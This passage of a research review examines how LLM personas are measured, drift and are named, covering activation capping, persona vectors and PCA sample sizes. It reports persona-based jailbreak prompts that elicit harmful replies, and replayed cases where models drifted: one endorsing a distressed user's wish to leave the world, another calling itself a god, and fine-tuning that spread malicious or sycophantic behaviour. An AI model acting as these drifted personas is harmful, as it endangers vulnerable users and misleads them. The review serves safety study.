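Here h is the model's activations, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed along v. If τ is 5 and the current position is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v to reach 5. A position of 7 stays as it is. Lu and colleagues capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

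They tested capping on 1,100 prompts that instruct a model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. Without capping, these prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50 percent. Capping probably alters many ordinary replies too, because the best value of τ was close to the default persona's average position, although the summary describes it as a light intervention that acts only outside the normal range.

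Those prompts impose a character all at once. The evidence on gradual drift comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, Qwen first hedged about whether it was conscious but ended by calling a user whose family was worried "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen kept hedging and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

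### Longer conversations and other models

Coding agents now work in sessions much longer than fifteen turns. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, in which developers used Claude Code or Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. At chosen points, they asked an unrelated question in a copy of the session, then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to an assistant's usual manner. They measured drift as the difference between this score and the score after meaningless filler of the same length.

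The researchers gave 23 models the same long session, and 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower afterwards than after filler. For example, a model that normally says it has no preferences might choose Python when asked for its favourite programming language. The gap from the filler scores averaged 0.72 points in the session's main analysis. It was already present at the first of 12 measurements and remained when the software replaced earlier parts of the conversation with a summary.

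This may not contradict Lu and colleagues' finding that coding keeps a model near its default. They measured activations while the model was helping with code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked about something else after much longer sessions. A model could remain a conventional assistant while working and still talk about itself differently afterwards. The change looks more like an early shift than a slow drift. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect, so it doesn't seem to depend on a particular history. In nearly all the models tested, one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and demonstrated the expected kind of answer reversed the shift.

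A model's conversation partner can also influence where its replies end up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns each and tracked the embeddings of their replies, after subtracting the average for each topic. When two copies of one model debated, their replies started near those of other models and then moved towards a region of their own. When different models debated, their replies usually moved towards each other, but not equally. GPT-4.1 nano was easily moved, while Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, and they picked up habits such as commenting on the debate itself.

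Ko and Geiping measure how distinct these regions are by taking the average squared distance from one model's final replies to those of the nearest other model, then dividing it by the spread of the first model's replies. They treat any score above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model scores above 1. But the average squared distance between two groups already includes the spread of both, so the score is always at least 1. Two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that. Repeated runs of selected models ended in similar places, which is better evidence than these scores.

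### When an axis changes its meaning

A character's trajectory can be interpreted only if the axes keep their meaning. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do, using a direction that separates true from false answers in the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They found this direction using yes-or-no questions, some of which followed an instruction to give opposite answers, so that it would reflect truth rather than just what the model was about to write.

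They then replayed a conversation in which the model promotes the spiritual power of chakras and calls itself a god. True and false answers to basic science questions mostly stayed on their original sides, but answers about chakras swapped, with the false ones now at the "factual" end. Gemma's own answers also changed, with accuracy falling from 78 percent to 0 on the chakra questions but only from 99 to 95 percent on general questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the readings flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. The effect was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and a 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Steering along a direction could also have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

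Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model's activations adapt to the role it is playing. If so, the direction tracks what the current character treats as true, and a flip is a sign that the persona has changed. They studied directions for facts and ethics, but the same could happen to a persona axis. Lu and colleagues derived the Assistant Axis from answers to single questions, so some of the drift they measured by turn 15 could be a change in what the axis means. Their test of harmful replies doesn't rule this out because it covers only two turns. A more direct check would be to have judges score how Assistant-like each reply is and compare those scores with the reply's position on the axis at every turn.

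### Changes during training

A persona can also move between checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that gave malicious answers to general questions after researchers fine-tuned it only to delete files by force. They argue that moving the model along an existing "evil" direction fits such examples more efficiently than learning the narrow task separately. Some kinds of fine-tuning can add a constant vector to the activations, and if that vector points along a persona vector, training has the same effect as steering.

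Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can be used to predict and control shifts in a model's character. A developer can find a trait's direction before fine-tuning and check afterwards whether the model has moved along it. Others have since adopted their method for finding these vectors.

The names of the directions should still be interpreted cautiously. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) used Chen and colleagues' trait directions to study a model fine-tuned on human text. The model moved 2.4 standard deviations towards "impolite", 2.1 towards "apathetic" and 1.5 towards "evil". People write more bluntly than chatbots do, so these shifts probably don't mean that the model became malicious. The paper treats the names as working labels rather than psychological assessments. It also separates two sources of movement, because fine-tuning changes both the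 text a model writes and its activations when it reads the same text.

The directions seem fairly durable during training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B could still steer the finished model. Later training mainly changed how strongly the traits appeared. Most of the suppression of traits came from direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

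Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tracked changes in behaviour instead of activations. They trained five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. If p is the rate in the training field and q the rate elsewhere, the results fit this equation:

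Φ⁻¹(q) = a + b × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A single line for all five models explained at least 90 percent of the variation in each of the 14 pairs of fields in the main analysis. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less accurate, explaining a median of 94 percent of the variation for sycophancy but 67 percent for unsafe advice.

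The slope could depend on which layers the researchers updated. When they trained on unsafe medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Suppose unsafe medical advice rises from 16 to 84 percent, which is two standard deviations, and unsafe repair advice starts at 2.3 percent. Unsafe repair advice would then rise to about 23 percent with the steeper slope and 10 percent with the shallower one. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

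### Sequences of types

Types can also describe change if a Markov model gives the probability of moving from each type to every other type at the next reply. In its simplest form, the next type depends only on the current one. To estimate the chance of going from INTJ to ENTJ, a researcher counts how often that change occurs and divides by the number of INTJ replies that are followed by another reply. This model suits a persona that switches suddenly, because it doesn't need positions between the types.

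In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) applied this method to behaviours instead of personality types. They classified each reply by whether the model refused a request, deferred to the user or gave a wrong answer. The average probabilities for refusals on one set of requests were as follows.

| Current reply | Next reply refuses | Next reply does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.90 | 0.10 |
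| Does not refuse | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A run of refusals would last ten replies on average. The two probabilities of staying in the same state add up to 1.57. A sum of 1 would mean that the current state has no effect on the next, and a sum of 2 would mean that the model never switches. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.57, the Markov equivalent of a return rate. Each reply multiplies the current state's influence by 0.57, so the influence halves about every 1.2 replies.

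The average sum over all six datasets was 1.31, but Simhi and colleagues had placed similar questions next to each other, so a model may have refused twice in a row simply because both requests were dangerous. To control for this, they also compared Llama 3.1 8B's replies to the same question after different previous replies. The sums for the two refusal datasets were only 1.17 and 1.05, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main experiment. The second test covered one model and only questions that it had answered both ways, so the comparison is rough, but similar questions probably explain much of the persistence. Lu and colleagues' finding about the latest message is consistent with this explanation.

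A Markov model needs no access to activations, so Simhi and colleagues could also apply it to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its main weakness is that it needs many probabilities: 240 for the sixteen MBTI types, because each type has 15 independent ones. Treating the four letters as separate two-state models reduces this to eight, but assumes that the letters switch independently. A simple linear model of movement in three dimensions needs 18 numbers: three for the resting position, nine for how each coordinate affects the next position, and six for the random variation. Simhi and colleagues also found that replies two or three steps back still helped predict the next one, so the current state alone wasn't quite enough.

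The two approaches can work together. Pielage, Hätscher and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines*, built a system for training medical students to calm difficult conversations. It scores each message for dominance and warmth, and uses the scores to update the probabilities of moving between a few states on each scale. Each state has its own prewritten instructions for the language model. The states are ordered along each scale, so the system can make a move to a neighbouring state more likely than a jump across several.

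### Which data would favour which?

Coordinates describe personas better if most steps are small, personas spend time between types, and a persona's exact position helps to predict where it goes next. A Markov model is better if personas stay almost still for long periods and then jump between the same few places. A trajectory would record these jumps as long steps but would not predict them.

A direct test would be to take all the replies with one label and check whether those closest to a border are more likely to be followed by a reply with a different label. If they are, the label discards useful information. If an Observer near the Resonator border is no more likely to become a Resonator than one far from it, the sequence of labels is enough. Researchers should run this test on conversations they did not use to draw the borders or estimate the probabilities.

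Researchers need to look at individual conversations as well as averages. Suppose 100 personas each make a single sudden switch, at turns spread evenly from 1 to 15. Their average position will fall smoothly, although no persona moved smoothly. Lu and colleagues' main curves are averages of this kind. Their individual case studies show both a slow decline, in conversations with distressed users, and an immediate drop, when Qwen became an insider-trading broker.

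## Saying what the axes mean

A plotted path shows how far a persona has moved, but readers also want to know how its character has changed. Most readers have some idea what "INTJ" or "conscientious" means, but they can't interpret "0.31 on component 3" until someone explains component 3. This is mainly a problem for axes that researchers calculate from data, since Big Five scores are also coordinates and their axes have familiar names.

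Even a familiar name for an axis can mislead. For example, when Han and colleagues made models "agreeable", the models were about as likely as before to give way to a user's opinion.

### Distances without names

One reply, made by Shigemura, is that readers can do without the axes because they can interpret the distances between personas. An inconsistency in the paper illustrates this. The text calls the first two axes Silence–Chaos and Logic–Emotion, but a plot of the same space labels them "Self-Consciousness" and "Longing-Elegy". The distance between the Observer and Resonator groups is 0.63 under either set of names. However, the two sets of names describe that difference in unrelated ways.

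Distances are most informative when measured to characters the reader already knows, as in "close to the tutor, far from the trickster". In three dimensions, the distances to four known personas fix a position exactly, provided the four don't lie in one plane. A researcher could therefore report those four distances instead of three coordinates without losing information. A space built from named roles, like that of Lu and colleagues, has many familiar personas to use as reference points.

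A single distance is much less informative, since Lu and colleagues' angel was about as far from the Assistant as their demon, which was more harmful. The reply also depends on personas that are close together in the space behaving alike, but Xu and colleagues found only a weak relationship between closeness and similar behavior. Distances can help someone find similar characters, but a developer can't tell from them which quality to strengthen or reduce.

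### Why calculated axes are hard to name

Principal component analysis orders axes by how much the personas vary along them, regardless of what the variation means. The first component may combine several qualities that happen to vary together. An important quality may barely show up because few personas in the sample differ in it. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, as *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) points out, so "warm" can be the positive end in one analysis and the negative end in another.

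Distances can't settle which axes are the right ones, because rotating the axes leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. Suppose a nurse scores 3 for warmth and 1 for dominance, while a drill sergeant scores −1 and 4. They differ by 4 and 3, so they are √(4² + 3²) = 5 apart. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new ones:

first new axis = (dominance + warmth)/√2

second new axis = (dominance − warmth)/√2

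| Persona | Warmth | Dominance | First new axis | Second new axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 3 | 1 | 2.83 | −1.41 |
| Drill sergeant | −1 | 4 | 2.12 | 3.54 |

The differences are now 0.71 and 4.95. Their squares are 0.5 and 24.5, which again sum to 25, so the distance is still 5. The first new axis could plausibly be called "outgoing", since warm and dominant people score highly on it, and the second could be called "harsh". The two personas, which differed in both warmth and dominance on the old axes, differ almost entirely in harshness on the new ones.

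Types depend on the choice of axes much more than distances do. Suppose a coach scores 1 for warmth and 3 for dominance. If we divide both axes at zero, the nurse and the coach are both "warm and dominant". After the rotation, the nurse scores −1.41 for harshness and the coach +1.41, so they belong to different types, although the distance between them is the same.

Principal component analysis picks one rotation, but that rotation is stable only if the components explain clearly different amounts of variation. If two of them explain nearly the same amount, a few changes to the sample can rotate both. Factor analysis, which produced the Big Five, usually makes the axes easier to name by rotating them until each characteristic counts strongly towards as few of them as possible.

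Calculated axes sometimes have a recognisable meaning without this step. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* analysed 385 trait directions in a model's activations. The first component explained 37 percent of the variation, the second 22 percent and the third less than 10 percent, so the first two are well separated. The first arranged traits by intellectual refinement and competence, and the second by warmth. People's impressions of one another follow much the same two dimensions, although the method was not designed to find them. Starting from trait words may have helped, however, because people use those words to judge one another.

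Rotating a space's axes preserves distances but may change other properties. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared the original axes of 12 models, one for each activation, with random rotations of those axes. The original axes corresponded better to other models, to human brain responses to language and to interpretable linguistic features, although they fell well short of the best possible match. This result concerns individual activations, so it doesn't establish what any persona component means. But persona researchers could make a similar comparison by asking people to name both principal components and randomly rotated axes. If people name both with equal confidence, their names are weak evidence of what the components mean.

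### Do different models have the same axes?

An axis that appears in several models is less likely to be a peculiarity of one. Lu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each role and a component, which they call the role's loading, and then correlated the loadings between models. They could not compare the components directly because each model has its own activation space.

| Component | Gemma | Qwen | Llama | Qwen–Llama correlation | Gemma's correlation with the others |
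|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Role-playing to Assistant-like | Above 0.92 | Above 0.92 |
| Second | Informal to systematic | Collective to individual | Collective to individual | 0.89 | Below 0.61 |
| Third | Solitary to relational? | Empathetic to blunt? | Passionate to robotic? | 0.56 | Near 0 |

Lu and colleagues included the question marks themselves. A correlation of 0.92 means the loadings in one model account for about 85 percent of the variation in another's, so the first component is nearly the same in all three models. For the third component, the figure is 31 percent between Qwen and Llama and near zero between either of them and Gemma.

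These correlations may understate how much the models have in common. Suppose the second and third components spanned the same plane in two models, but were rotated by 45 degrees in one of them. Each component would then correlate with its counterpart at only about 0.71, even though the roles were arranged identically in both models. A fairer comparison would first rotate one model's leading components to fit the other's as closely as possible.

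The three models may also agree because they played the same roles and answered the same questions. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) calculated principal components for the vocabulary of four books, including *War and Peace* and *On the Origin of Species*, and found that the first component was common to all four and reflected the embedding space rather than the books. One end of the second component varied with the book, with military words for *War and Peace*, while the other end had the same colloquial words in every novel. A persona researcher could check for components like these by repeating the analysis on answers that a model wrote without an assigned role. A component that also appears in those answers probably isn't about the roles.

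Even an axis that two models share may have the wrong name. In both Qwen and Llama, the "collective" end of the second component includes swarm, hive and egregore (a being formed from a group's shared thoughts), but Qwen's also includes purist and Llama's includes avatar. The "individual" end includes teenager, amateur and procrastinator in both models. The axis could just as well run from non-human to human, or from solemn to silly. Placing a jury (a group of ordinary people) and a ghost (a non-human individual) on the axis would help to decide. If the jury falls near the hive and the ghost near the teenager, "collective to individual" is the better name.

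### Familiar traits in a space learned from writing

Calculated axes would be easier to name if they coincided with the traits in personality tests. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they do, although its space describes people who write online rather than personas. Cho and Cheong gave each person a vector of 128 numbers, which an adapter converted into a prefix for Qwen2.5 3B. Training, which used no personality labels, adjusted the vector to make that person's posts more probable, and more probable than they would be with someone else's vector.

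Cho and Cheong then tested whether the vectors contained MBTI preferences, using forum users' self-reported types. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the 128 numbers chosen to best separate, for example, thinkers from feelers. They evaluated it by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen thinker a higher score than a randomly chosen feeler. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

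| MBTI preference | AUC |
|---|---|
| Thinking–Feeling | 0.741 |
| Extraversion–Introversion | 0.687 |
| Judging–Perceiving | 0.647 |
| Sensing–Intuition | 0.644 |

If scores in each group are normally distributed, the average scores of thinkers and feelers differ by about 0.9 standard deviations, and those of sensing and intuitive types by about 0.5. The groups overlap a lot, but the vectors contain some information about all four preferences. This information also affects what the model writes. When Qwen answered interview questions using a person's vector, a scorer trained on human posts recovered that person's preferences with an average AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.468 when Qwen used a stranger's vector.

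Yet Cho and Cheong report that none of the ten leading principal components correlated significantly with any of the four preferences. A trait can therefore have a direction in a space without being one of the main ways its points differ. The probe finds that direction by adding up small contributions from many components, which requires labelled examples. These writers may differ most in their favourite topics or vocabulary.

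The strongest of the 40 correlations, 0.393 between the second component and Thinking–Feeling, casts some doubt on this result. With the 120 people held out from the MBTI data, a correlation that large would easily remain significant after the paper's correction for multiple comparisons. It would lose significance only with about 65 people or fewer, so either the test used a smaller group or the result is wrong. If thinkers and feelers are about equally common, this correlation corresponds to an AUC of about 0.73, nearly as high as the probe's. Picking the strongest of 40 correlations exaggerates it somewhat, but the second component may still be a rough Thinking–Feeling axis. The conclusion is safer for the other three preferences, which had lower correlations.

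Cho and Cheong also found that the four trait directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.105. They take this to mean that the vectors store the traits largely independently. But random directions in 128 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.07, so imprecise probes would give a similar result.

The same vectors partly worked in another model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a new adapter. A scorer recovered people's preferences from the model's text with an average AUC of 0.592, compared with 0.492 when the model used the wrong person's vector. Extraversion did not carry over, since the wrong vectors gave a higher AUC (0.580) than the right ones (0.529). A shared set of coordinates for different models therefore looks possible, but this set is not yet reliable.

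Personas may not vary in the same ways people do, as the Assistant-like first component suggests. But anyone who wants familiar traits as axes should probably derive them from labelled examples, as with persona vectors, rather than rely on principal components.

### Testing a name

Lu and colleagues named components by the roles at each end. This is quick, but it ignores the roles in the middle, and people are good at finding a theme in any five words. A stricter method would choose the name using half of the roles, then test whether it predicts where the other half fall on the component.

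*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied a similar method to words. It examined ten components of a space learned for controlling sycophancy, using the logit lens, which shows which words a direction makes a model more likely to write. The words at one end were consistently ones such as "reasoning", "rationale" and "formally". The other end mixed words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "sure", with fragments of computer code, such as "MockMvc". The label "analytical to agreeable" would therefore describe the first end well but only part of the second.

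Blind human ratings test a name more thoroughly. Raters read texts from along the whole axis without knowing their positions, and score each text for the proposed quality and several alternatives. If "chaotic" is the right name, ratings of chaos should track position on the axis more closely than ratings of emotion. Shigemura concedes that the Emotional Vector Space lacks this validation and that the names of its three groups may be "researcher impositions". Shigemura also acknowledges that the evaluation is partly circular, because a language model supplied some of the scores for text written by a language model.

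Rival names are especially important for this space because its axes seem to overlap. Shigemura reports correlations of −0.15 to 0.12 among the features behind the three axes and treats the axes as independent. But the paper's centroids and covariance matrices imply much stronger correlations if the three groups are about equal in size.

| Pair of axes | Reported correlation | Implied correlation |
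|---|---|---|
| Silence–Chaos and Logic–Emotion | 0.12 | −0.83 |
| Silence–Chaos and Loneliness–Resonance | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| Logic–Emotion and Loneliness–Resonance | −0.15 | −0.86 |

If the axes were put on the same scale, one component would account for about 87 percent of the variation, running from calm, logical, detached texts to chaotic, emotional, engaging ones. Readers might well see the three names as different words for one contrast.

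Steering tests whether moving a model along an axis changes the quality the axis is named for. Models that Lu and colleagues steered towards the Assistant gave fewer harmful answers to prompts that imposed a dangerous character. The models usually still engaged with the question but redirected it to something harmless. When steered away from the Assistant, Qwen took on human identities, Gemma took on non-human ones, and Llama split evenly between the two. This supports "Assistant" as the name of one end, but the other end has no clearer name than "not the Assistant".

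Steering can't always separate qualities that change together. In the earlier example, moving a persona towards "harsh" also makes it more dominant and less warm. Judges should therefore score the rival qualities too and see which one changes most consistently.

A good name should also predict behaviour that researchers did not use to choose it. Position on the Assistant Axis predicted harmful replies moderately well, but that doesn't make "harmful" a suitable name, as the angel and the demon show. If "solitary to relational" is a good name for Gemma's third component, steering towards the teacher and tutor end should make Gemma ask users more about themselves. If Gemma only explains things more simply, "scholarly to instructional" would be a better name.

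### Turning activations into words

New tools for translating activations into words could reduce the guesswork in naming axes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that can help safety within 18 months, including monitoring that inspects activations directly, partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning.

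Some of these tools produce single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model is ready to express at each point in its processing. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) improved the lens, partly by filtering out spurious words. The improved version is a single linear map for each layer, so in principle it can translate a direction, such as a persona component, as well as the activations at one word. The filter might also remove code fragments like those in the sycophancy components. But a model with a terse persona isn't necessarily about to say "terse", so the lens may not produce a useful word for an axis that describes manner.

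Other tools write whole descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation vector into text and another to turn the text back into activations. They measured success by how much of the variation survives the round trip:

share recovered = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

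The trained systems recovered 0.6 to 0.8. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description of its activations, changed related words too, and converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations. Steering Claude along the difference between the two sets of activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

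The same steps could test the name of a persona axis. A researcher could take a description of a persona's activations, change "prefers to work alone" to "enjoys teaching others", and convert both versions back into activations. If the direction from the first to the second had a high cosine with Gemma's third component, that would support naming the component "solitary to relational". Repeating this with other edits would show whether a different name fits better.

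The descriptions need checking. They tend to get the theme right but can include invented details, such as a king when the passage is about a dynasty and mentions no king. They may also omit a minor axis. In ordinary chats, Lu and colleagues' persona components together explained at most about a third of the variation in activations, so a description could recover most of the variation and still omit the third component.

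## Checking a space built from few personas

A researcher calculates an axis from a particular set of personas, and a different set might give a different axis. In the earlier example with exclamation marks and emotion words, adding an auctioneer to four characters reversed the relationship that the first component seemed to show. Nobody can include every character, so researchers need ways to tell which features of a space would remain if they chose different personas.

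### Counting texts and counting personas

More texts from the same personas can't replace new personas, and how much they add depends on how alike one persona's texts are. Suppose there are N texts, with m from each persona, and a share r of the variation lies between personas, with the rest between texts by the same persona. For estimating an average, the texts are worth this many independent ones:

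N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0, every text counts in full. If r is 1, all of a persona's texts are the same, so each persona counts once.

*Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) studies the cultural values that a system called JEV expresses under different personas, and it comes very close to the second case. Over 30 repeated calls, r was 0.997, so 30 answers gave barely more information than one. The paper therefore uses the number of personas as its sample size, regardless of the number of calls.

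In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters of different intensities in separate conversations. About 90 percent of the variation in scores was between personas, and only about 7 percent was between conversations under identical conditions. Given those figures, holding 100 conversations with each persona instead of one would reduce the variance of an overall average by about 7 percent, while doubling the number of personas would halve it. The 90 percent figure is probably higher than usual because the personas were designed to differ in intensity.

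Shigemura's 152 persona texts come from 47 sessions, about three per session. To test whether the three groups of personas differ on the Logic–Emotion axis, Shigemura uses an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside them, and gets F(2, 149) = 87.3. The 149 is the 152 texts minus the 3 groups, so the test treats every text as independent. If the correlation r between texts from the same session were 0.9, the 152 texts would carry about as much information as 51 independent texts.

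Correcting this mistake would not change the conclusion. Even if all the texts in a session were identical, F would fall only to about 26, and the probability of such a large difference by chance would still be below one in ten million. (The figure of 87.3 is doubtful anyway, since the group averages and standard deviations in the paper imply an F above 400.)

The small number of groups is a harder problem to fix. Any three points lie in a plane, so the three centroids can differ in at most two dimensions. Differences between these groups therefore cannot show that a third axis is necessary, however many texts each group contains.

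### Three dimensions or five

Shigemura argues that a five-dimensional space would risk overfitting with only 246 documents, but that depends on what the researcher estimates from those documents.

If the weights in an axis's formula, such as those for second-person pronouns and rhetorical questions, are fixed in advance, nothing is estimated from the sample, and adding two more such axes adds no risk of overfitting. Shigemura's formulas contain more than 20 weights, including 0.35 for varied vocabulary and 2.5 for words such as "heart" and "soul", and Shigemura describes some of them as "empirically set". If Shigemura adjusted the weights to suit these texts, they are fitted parameters, and even three axes could overfit.

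The groups do require estimates. Describing k groups in d dimensions takes an average for each group on each axis and a covariance matrix for each group:

number of parameters = k × [d + d(d + 1)/2]

For three groups, this gives 27 parameters in three dimensions and 60 in five. The 152 texts have 456 coordinates in three dimensions, about 17 per parameter, and 760 in five, about 13 per parameter. Counting each session only once reduces these ratios to about five and four.

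Five dimensions are therefore somewhat riskier for this purpose. The Mahalanobis distances between texts and groups depend on the covariance matrices, and estimating a matrix from few personas makes those distances too large. With 16 independent personas in a group and normally distributed coordinates, squared distances are on average 36 percent too large in three dimensions and 67 percent too large in five. A researcher could reduce the problem by having all three groups share one covariance matrix. A five-dimensional model would then need only 30 parameters, three more than Shigemura's version, and its squared distances would be about 16 percent too large.

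Shigemura's proposed shortcut for real-time use poses a much bigger risk. It skips the formulas and converts a text's 768-number embedding directly into three coordinates, using weights learned from labelled examples. This requires 2,307 parameters (3 × 768 weights plus three constants).

Each axis has 769 of these parameters, but 152 texts supply only 152 equations. With more unknowns than equations, an exact solution generally exists whatever the labels are. If someone assigned the texts random coordinates, the shortcut could usually reproduce them perfectly but would be useless on a new text. Using three axes instead of five doesn't prevent this, because the shortcut is fitted to each axis separately.

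Even if a researcher shrinks the embedding to a few numbers before fitting, those numbers can still fit chance patterns. With k predictors and n independent cases, a linear fit explains on average k/(n − 1) of the variation in random labels. Twenty predictors would explain 13 percent with 152 independent texts and 43 percent with 47 independent sessions.

### When a calculated axis is real

Principal component analysis estimates the whole direction of an axis from the sample, so the number of personas matters much more than it does for a fixed formula. Suppose each persona is a point in p dimensions, there are n personas, and γ = p/n. Random noise has variance 1 in every direction, and one real axis adds further variance s. The squared cosine between the calculated axis and the real one is then approximately:

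cos² = (1 − γ/s²) / (1 + γ/s)

This holds if s is greater than √γ. Otherwise the cosine is zero, so the calculated axis is unrelated to the real one. Earlier researchers had already found this result, and Johnstone and Yang (2018) prove it in *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*. Nadler (2008) derives a version with an adjustable noise level in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*.

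The same papers give formulas for the variance a researcher would see along the calculated axis. The variance is (1 + s)(1 + γ/s) when the calculation picks up the real axis, and (1 + √γ)² when there is only noise. For p = 5,000 and s = 20, the results are as follows.

| | 50 personas | 400 personas |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between calculated and real axis | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the sample along the calculated axis | 126 | 34 |
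| Largest variance from noise alone | 121 | 21 |
| Variance of new personas along the calculated axis | 3.5 | 13 |

Along the axis found from 50 personas, the sample varies 126 times as much as noise does in a typical direction. Noise alone would produce a figure of 121, and new personas hardly vary along this axis. The real axis has a variance of 21, which is large for one direction, but the noise in 5,000 directions adds up to 5,000, so the real axis holds only 0.4 percent of the total variation. With so many directions, the noise of 50 personas will always happen to line up along one of them.

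With 12 personas, √γ is 20.4, so the calculation would miss this axis completely. About 2,400 personas would give a cosine of 0.95 between the calculated axis and the real one. The threshold is less sharp in real samples, but Nadler shows that the calculated axis can still suddenly stop tracking the real one when a random direction in the noise accounts for more of the sample's variance.

The formula assumes that the personas are independent draws and that both p and n are large. It also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, independent across dimensions and unrelated to the real axis, and that extreme values are rare enough for the fourth moment to be finite. Persona data break some of these assumptions. People or language models choose the personas, and a list that includes both a ghost and a wraith has fewer independent characters than entries. In activations, a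 few dimensions often vary much more than the rest, so a strong component may just reflect one of those dimensions. The formula is best used to estimate roughly how many personas a study needs.

A small sample can still recover an axis that dominates a space. If a single axis held 30 percent of the variation in 5,000 dimensions, 50 personas would be enough to estimate it with a cosine of 0.98 to the true axis. In Lu and colleagues' role vectors for Gemma, four components account for 70 percent of the variation. Beckmann and Butlin point out that these vectors have more than 4,000 dimensions. With 448 vectors of uniform noise, the top four components would account for less than 2 percent. Small samples mainly make minor axes unreliable. This may help explain why the first component was nearly the same in all three of Lu and colleagues' models while the third was not, though the models may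 also differ.

### More texts or more personas

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed number of texts among personas. Suppose that the noise has two sources. Each persona has peculiarities of its own, with variance 1 in every direction, and each text adds variance 9 because of its topic and wording. Averaging m texts reduces the second part to 9/m, so a real axis with variance 20 has a strength relative to the noise of:

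s = 20 / (1 + 9/m)

With 5,000 dimensions and 4,000 texts in total, the cosine between the calculated and real axes depends on how many personas share the texts.

| Personas | Texts per persona | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.69 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.65 |

With 50 personas and one text each, the cosine would be zero. More texts per persona would raise it, but not above 0.35, even if the number of texts were unlimited. The best balance between the number of personas and the number of texts per persona depends on how noisy single texts are, which a researcher can estimate from a small pilot study. Activations need more texts per persona than questionnaire scores do, because activations also reflect the subject of each text.

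### Five checks

A researcher can check a persona space without knowing s or trusting the assumptions behind the formula.

1. Set some personas aside with all their texts, calculate the axes from the others, and measure how much the held-out personas vary along those axes.
2. Divide the personas into two random halves, calculate the axes separately in each half, and compare them. Repeat this with several random divisions.
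3. Shuffle the data many times and recalculate the components, to see how strong a component chance can produce. Keep only the real components that are stronger than, say, 95 percent of the shuffled ones.
4. Draw new samples from the existing personas and see how much the axes and positions change.
5. Repeat the study with another model and another list of personas.

The first check fails if a persona has texts on both sides of the division, because the axes may then fit that persona's particular habits. It also fails if each held-out persona closely resembles one that was not held out. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a probe of a model's activations works for personas other than the one it was trained on. It measured the preferences of 15 personas and the default assistant over 500 tasks, then selected a set of six that were spread out. If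 the personas all came from one region, success might show only that the probe works for that kind of character.

Shigemura compares an automatic clustering of the 152 texts with hand-assigned labels for the same texts and reports 89 percent agreement. That figure doesn't measure how well the clusters would sort texts from a new session.

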